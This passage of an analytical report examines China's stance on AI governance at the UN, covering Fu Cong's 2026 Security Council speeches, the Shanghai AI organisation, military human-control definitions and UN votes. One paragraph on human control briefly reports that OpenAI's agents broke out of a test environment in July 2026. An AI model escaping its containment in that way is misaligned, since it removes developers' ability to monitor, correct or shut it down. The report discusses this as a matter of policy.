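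Xinhua reports that Fu asked for a global framework "with broad consensus". A government that must consent to a rule can usually block it, so the American objection to "centralized control" does not describe his proposal. Guterres had gone further the day before, calling for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk backed by independent oversight. Reports of Fu's speech do not show him supporting such oversight. China and the United States disagreed about the UN's role, and the Center on International Cooperation says they answered France "from opposite positions", but neither offered to let an international body inspect or halt work in its own laboratories.

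Barrot said that companies must not develop AI faster than people can understand, assess and control its risks, and he urged states to write rules together within the UN. France thus agreed with China that the rules should be made in the UN, but it put more weight on the danger that had prompted the meeting. France also wanted more from the Council than Fu did, arguing that AI is a matter of international peace and security because it gives more people access to dangerous knowledge about cyber, biological and chemical weapons. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, agreed, saying that technology affecting war and sovereignty is "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International.

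The British foreign secretary, Miliband, spoke mostly about what governments should do at home. He said they had to make sure that AI was safe and that its makers were transparent, and to prepare better for accidents. He argued that countries would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place.

Russia's deputy ambassador wanted human control over AI, but said each state should decide on its own controls. He insisted that international talks remain between governments and proceed by consensus. Russia was therefore closer to the United States than to France on national control, though it did not share the US hostility to UN talks. Fu's position overlapped with Russia's on consensus and with France's on a common framework. He did not say how much a state would have to change its own rules to fit that framework.

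### The UN as main channel and the organisation in Shanghai

Fu called for "genuine multilateralism", with the UN as the main channel for governing AI and a larger voice for developing countries. Many delegations wanted to discuss AI at the UN. That week, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's debate mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But Fu ended his speech by promoting a different institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which he said had been set up in Shanghai on China's initiative.

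Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, and China launched it a year later. It had 29 founding nations (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026), about 15 percent of the UN's 193 members. Fu said more countries were welcome to join.

He also called it the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Fifteen founding members, including the United States and the European Union, had already started the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and it later merged its work with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments belonged to the Partnership but had not set it up as a separate international organisation, so Fu's claim could be right if he meant a body of that kind.

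The Shanghai organisation is separate from the UN's panel and Dialogue, which the General Assembly created for all its members, and states have to join it. Their work could fit together, with the panel assessing evidence, the Dialogue letting every government state its views, and the Shanghai organisation supplying practical help, for which the UN has little money.

Leaders who attended the launch emphasised this kind of help. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, including wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, called the moment a historic chance to move beyond zero-sum competition. He also offered to host a regional office and suggested a "digital bridge" with China under the Belt and Road programme. The organisation may be useful to these governments even if it never writes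 a global rule.

Critics can reply that China is weakening the channel it claims to support. As founder and host, China is likely to have more influence over the agenda in Shanghai than in the General Assembly, where the United States and European countries also sit. A country that depends on the organisation for computing power may find it hard to oppose China when states negotiate rules at the UN. Although membership is open, an organisation that China leads and the United States stays out of could still deepen the division in technical standards that Fu warned about.

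China's wording leaves room for both institutions, since a main channel need not be the only one. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło see deliberate ambiguity as the central feature of how China talks about AI at the UN, with broad principles instead of precise commitments. In the reports of his speech, Fu does not say which decisions belong to the UN and which to Shanghai.

Chinese analyst Chen Jing, of the Society for the Study of Technological and Strategic Trends, suggested a more specific role for the UN. Chen told the Global Times that it could host shared systems for reporting software vulnerabilities and detecting deepfakes, with technical help from China and Western countries. Such systems would not require Washington to accept global governance of AI, and would be similar to the incident reporting that the American executives had requested.

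## The speech of November 2026 and what China means by human control

Fu next spoke about AI in the Council on 24 November 2026, at an open debate called by Latvia. Latvia was holding the presidency for the first time and had made new technologies one of its two priorities for the month, alongside Ukraine, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026). President Edgars Rinkēvičs chaired the debate. *Valsts prezidents vada ANO Drošības padomes augsta līmeņa atklātās debates* (2026), a notice from his office, the Valsts prezidenta kanceleja, gives the subject as conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change.

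The Council had just begun to give the subject more regular attention. A new informal group of its experts on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported. Three days later, a UN weapons conference in Geneva ended in disappointment for the roughly 100 countries that wanted to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. The conference, which decides by consensus, agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

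Guterres told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future" and again asked states to start negotiating a treaty. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also called building AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons a recipe for catastrophe, and said nobody should use AI as an "alibi" to escape accountability. He wanted governments to hold AI companies to account as they do the makers of aircraft and medicines. India, which is not a Council member, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict. Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that India's ambassador also said AI analysis and satellite images could help the UN anticipate crises.

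### Fu's speech

Xinhua's Chinese-language report gives the fullest account of what Fu said. He said that AI and unmanned systems, such as drones, could help keep the peace or aggravate conflicts, depending on whether people used and governed them responsibly. He asked countries not to stretch the idea of national security, put up technological barriers or incite confrontation between blocs. The speech was milder than his September one, and Xinhua does not report him using the words "hegemony" or "small circles". He again called the UN the main channel, this time for governing technology in general.

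Fu said that countries should treat safety and controllability as a minimum requirement, no matter how technology changes. He did not say how to test whether a system meets this requirement, or what should happen to one that fails.

He also opposed using a technological advantage to violate other countries' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs. China had made a similar point in its 2021 paper on military AI. Other governments accuse China of the same thing. The United States, for example, says Chinese state hackers have broken into American power and water networks, which China denies.

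Fu wanted countries to stop false information and hate speech from damaging social stability or disrupting peace processes. Guterres also worried about peace talks, saying that parties must agree on what is real before they can agree on peace. But he asked technology companies to detect campaigns that spread falsehoods and incite violence, which is a narrower task than protecting "social stability", a reason China gives for censoring political speech at home.

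In his most original point, Fu said that new technology had greatly shortened the cycle of gathering information and acting on it. He argued that the more information comes in and the more urgent a situation looks, the more the parties need to stay calm and leave enough time for diplomacy. The worry is sound, because a government that receives an automated warning of an attack may feel that it has minutes to respond, and the warning may be wrong. But a government that waits also risks being hit first, so it has reason to slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same. Hotlines or limits on automated responses could help create that expectation, but Fu is not reported to have proposed either.

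He also said that countries must respond to AI's endogenous and derivative risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's English report, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), leaves out this sentence, along with the passages on disinformation and on time for diplomacy.

### What human control could require

In war, the strictest version of human control requires a person to approve each strike. That person would need enough time and information to judge the target, and the authority to refuse. If an officer has to approve a computer's suggestions every few seconds, the software is in effect choosing the targets, even though the officer formally complies with the rule.

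A looser rule would let a weapon find and attack targets by itself as long as a commander could stop it. To do so, the commander would have to notice a mistake before the weapon struck and have a working radio link. Armies want autonomous drones partly because the enemy can jam such links.

Outside war, human control could mean that developers can correct a model or shut it down. To do so, they have to monitor what it does and keep it from escaping to computers they do not run. OpenAI failed at this in July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test environment. Human control in this sense would conflict with the open-source policy Fu promoted in September, because developers cannot recall models that others have copied.

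Fu's November sentence covers AI in general and applies at all times. It would rule out a system that nobody could stop. He did not say which people must have control or what they must be able to do, so he did not commit China to having a person approve each strike. He came closer to that in September, when he said of military AI that people must always keep the final power to decide, though the power to cancel an attack might also count as final.

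Fu's November sentence about control probably applied to more than weapons, since he linked control to the risks of the technology as a whole. If so, it covers the loss of control that Bengio had described to the Council in September. But Fu did not say what a developer should do to prevent that loss.

### What China accepts in weapons

China has been more precise in its papers on weapons. In a paper submitted to the Geneva arms control talks in December 2021, it said that weapon systems using AI must be under human control, that people must be able to halt them at any time, and that people bear ultimate responsibility. But it asked only for "necessary" interaction between people and machines, taking into account the combat environment and the type of weapon. An army could meet these conditions without having a person approve each strike.

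China drew the line more exactly in a working paper of July 2022, in which it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

- **Lethality.** The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- **Autonomy.** No person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination.** Nobody can stop it once it has started.
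- **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- **Evolution.** It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

An acceptable weapon, by contrast, may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend it at any time and it can be used within the laws of war.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, the category is nearly empty, because few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that might attack their own troops. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would fall outside the category. China can therefore say that it opposes autonomous killing machines while keeping the right to build most of the weapons that worry campaigners. In 2018, it said that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development.

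The definition has some value, because a stop function is a real technical requirement. An army that followed it would have to give up weapons that operate entirely out of contact. Some drones already sold by Chinese manufacturers may not meet it. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, accused these manufacturers of selling drones advertised as capable of lethal strikes with full autonomy.

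China has since kept to the general principle. On 15 June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told UN talks on military AI that "all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times". The word "relevant" leaves some doubt about which weapons he meant. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he also called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and asked for rules based on consensus.

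At the Geneva conference in November, China was reportedly among the states that supported a new protocol on autonomous weapons or were willing to consider one. The source is Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. According to that report, Russia was mainly to blame for the collapse of the talks. If China was willing, it was less of an obstacle than Russia or the United States, but a protocol that used China's definition would ban very little.

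### Summits and votes

Until 2024, governments discussed military AI mostly in smaller groups outside the UN, as UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* explains. The best known of these discussions are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. China endorsed the non-binding call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. It attended the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not join about 60 countries in endorsing a "blueprint for action", which included human judgment and control over the use of force. When reporters asked why, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson referred to the Global AI Governance Initiative and said that China would remain open and constructive, but did not name any specific objection to the blueprint. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but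 China and the United States did not.

China's votes in the General Assembly are also mixed:

| Date | Subject | For, against, abstaining | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2024 | Military AI | 159, 2, 5 | For | For |
| 1 December 2025 | Military AI | 167, 5, 5 | Probably for | Against |
| 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Abstained | Against |
| 1 December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118, 9, 44 | Abstained | Against |

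China voted in favour of the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, its voting record shows. The resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that opposed each text and those that abstained on military AI and on autonomous weapons. China is on neither list for military AI, so it either voted in favour again or did not vote.

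That resolution set up the informal talks in Geneva at which Shen later spoke. The United States had changed sides since 2024, and its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

China abstained, however, on the resolution on autonomous weapons, in which the Assembly asked the Geneva group to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The UN's summary does not explain why. China has long argued that the Geneva talks are the right place for this subject, and it may have disliked the Assembly's call for wider discussions. It may also have wanted to avoid committing to negotiations before others accepted its definition.

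In the nuclear resolution, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of the systems that governments use to command their nuclear forces and communicate with them. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained, while the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. The UN summary does not give China's reasons either. Japan told the Assembly's disarmament committee that it abstained because it wanted more balance between AI's risks and opportunities, according to United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons.

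A state's vote on this resolution is weak evidence of whether it wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France voted no, though all three had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use these weapons. But China's abstention shows that its support for human control of AI "at all times" does not extend to every UN text that calls for it.

### What China and the United States have agreed

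China's clearest shared commitment with the United States concerns nuclear weapons. When Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. Both governments published this in their accounts of the meeting, and Fu repeated it to the Council a month later. It is a political statement with no means of checking compliance, and it is narrower than the Assembly's 2025 resolution. Under it, a government could let AI interpret satellite warnings and recommend a launch, provided that a person made the final decision.

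*US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute called for practical talks between the United States and China on AI in war. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The dialogue and channel could be more useful than another declaration, since officials need to know whom to call when a system goes wrong. But the announcement did not define human control.

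Xi and President Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, days before Fu's speech. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, according to China's account of the talks, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", almost exactly the words Fu used in the Council. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, American officials at the Geneva conference said the presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons.

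US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, so it rests on Bessent's word. Even if his account is right, "involved" could mean approving each strike or merely switching on the weapon that chooses the targets.
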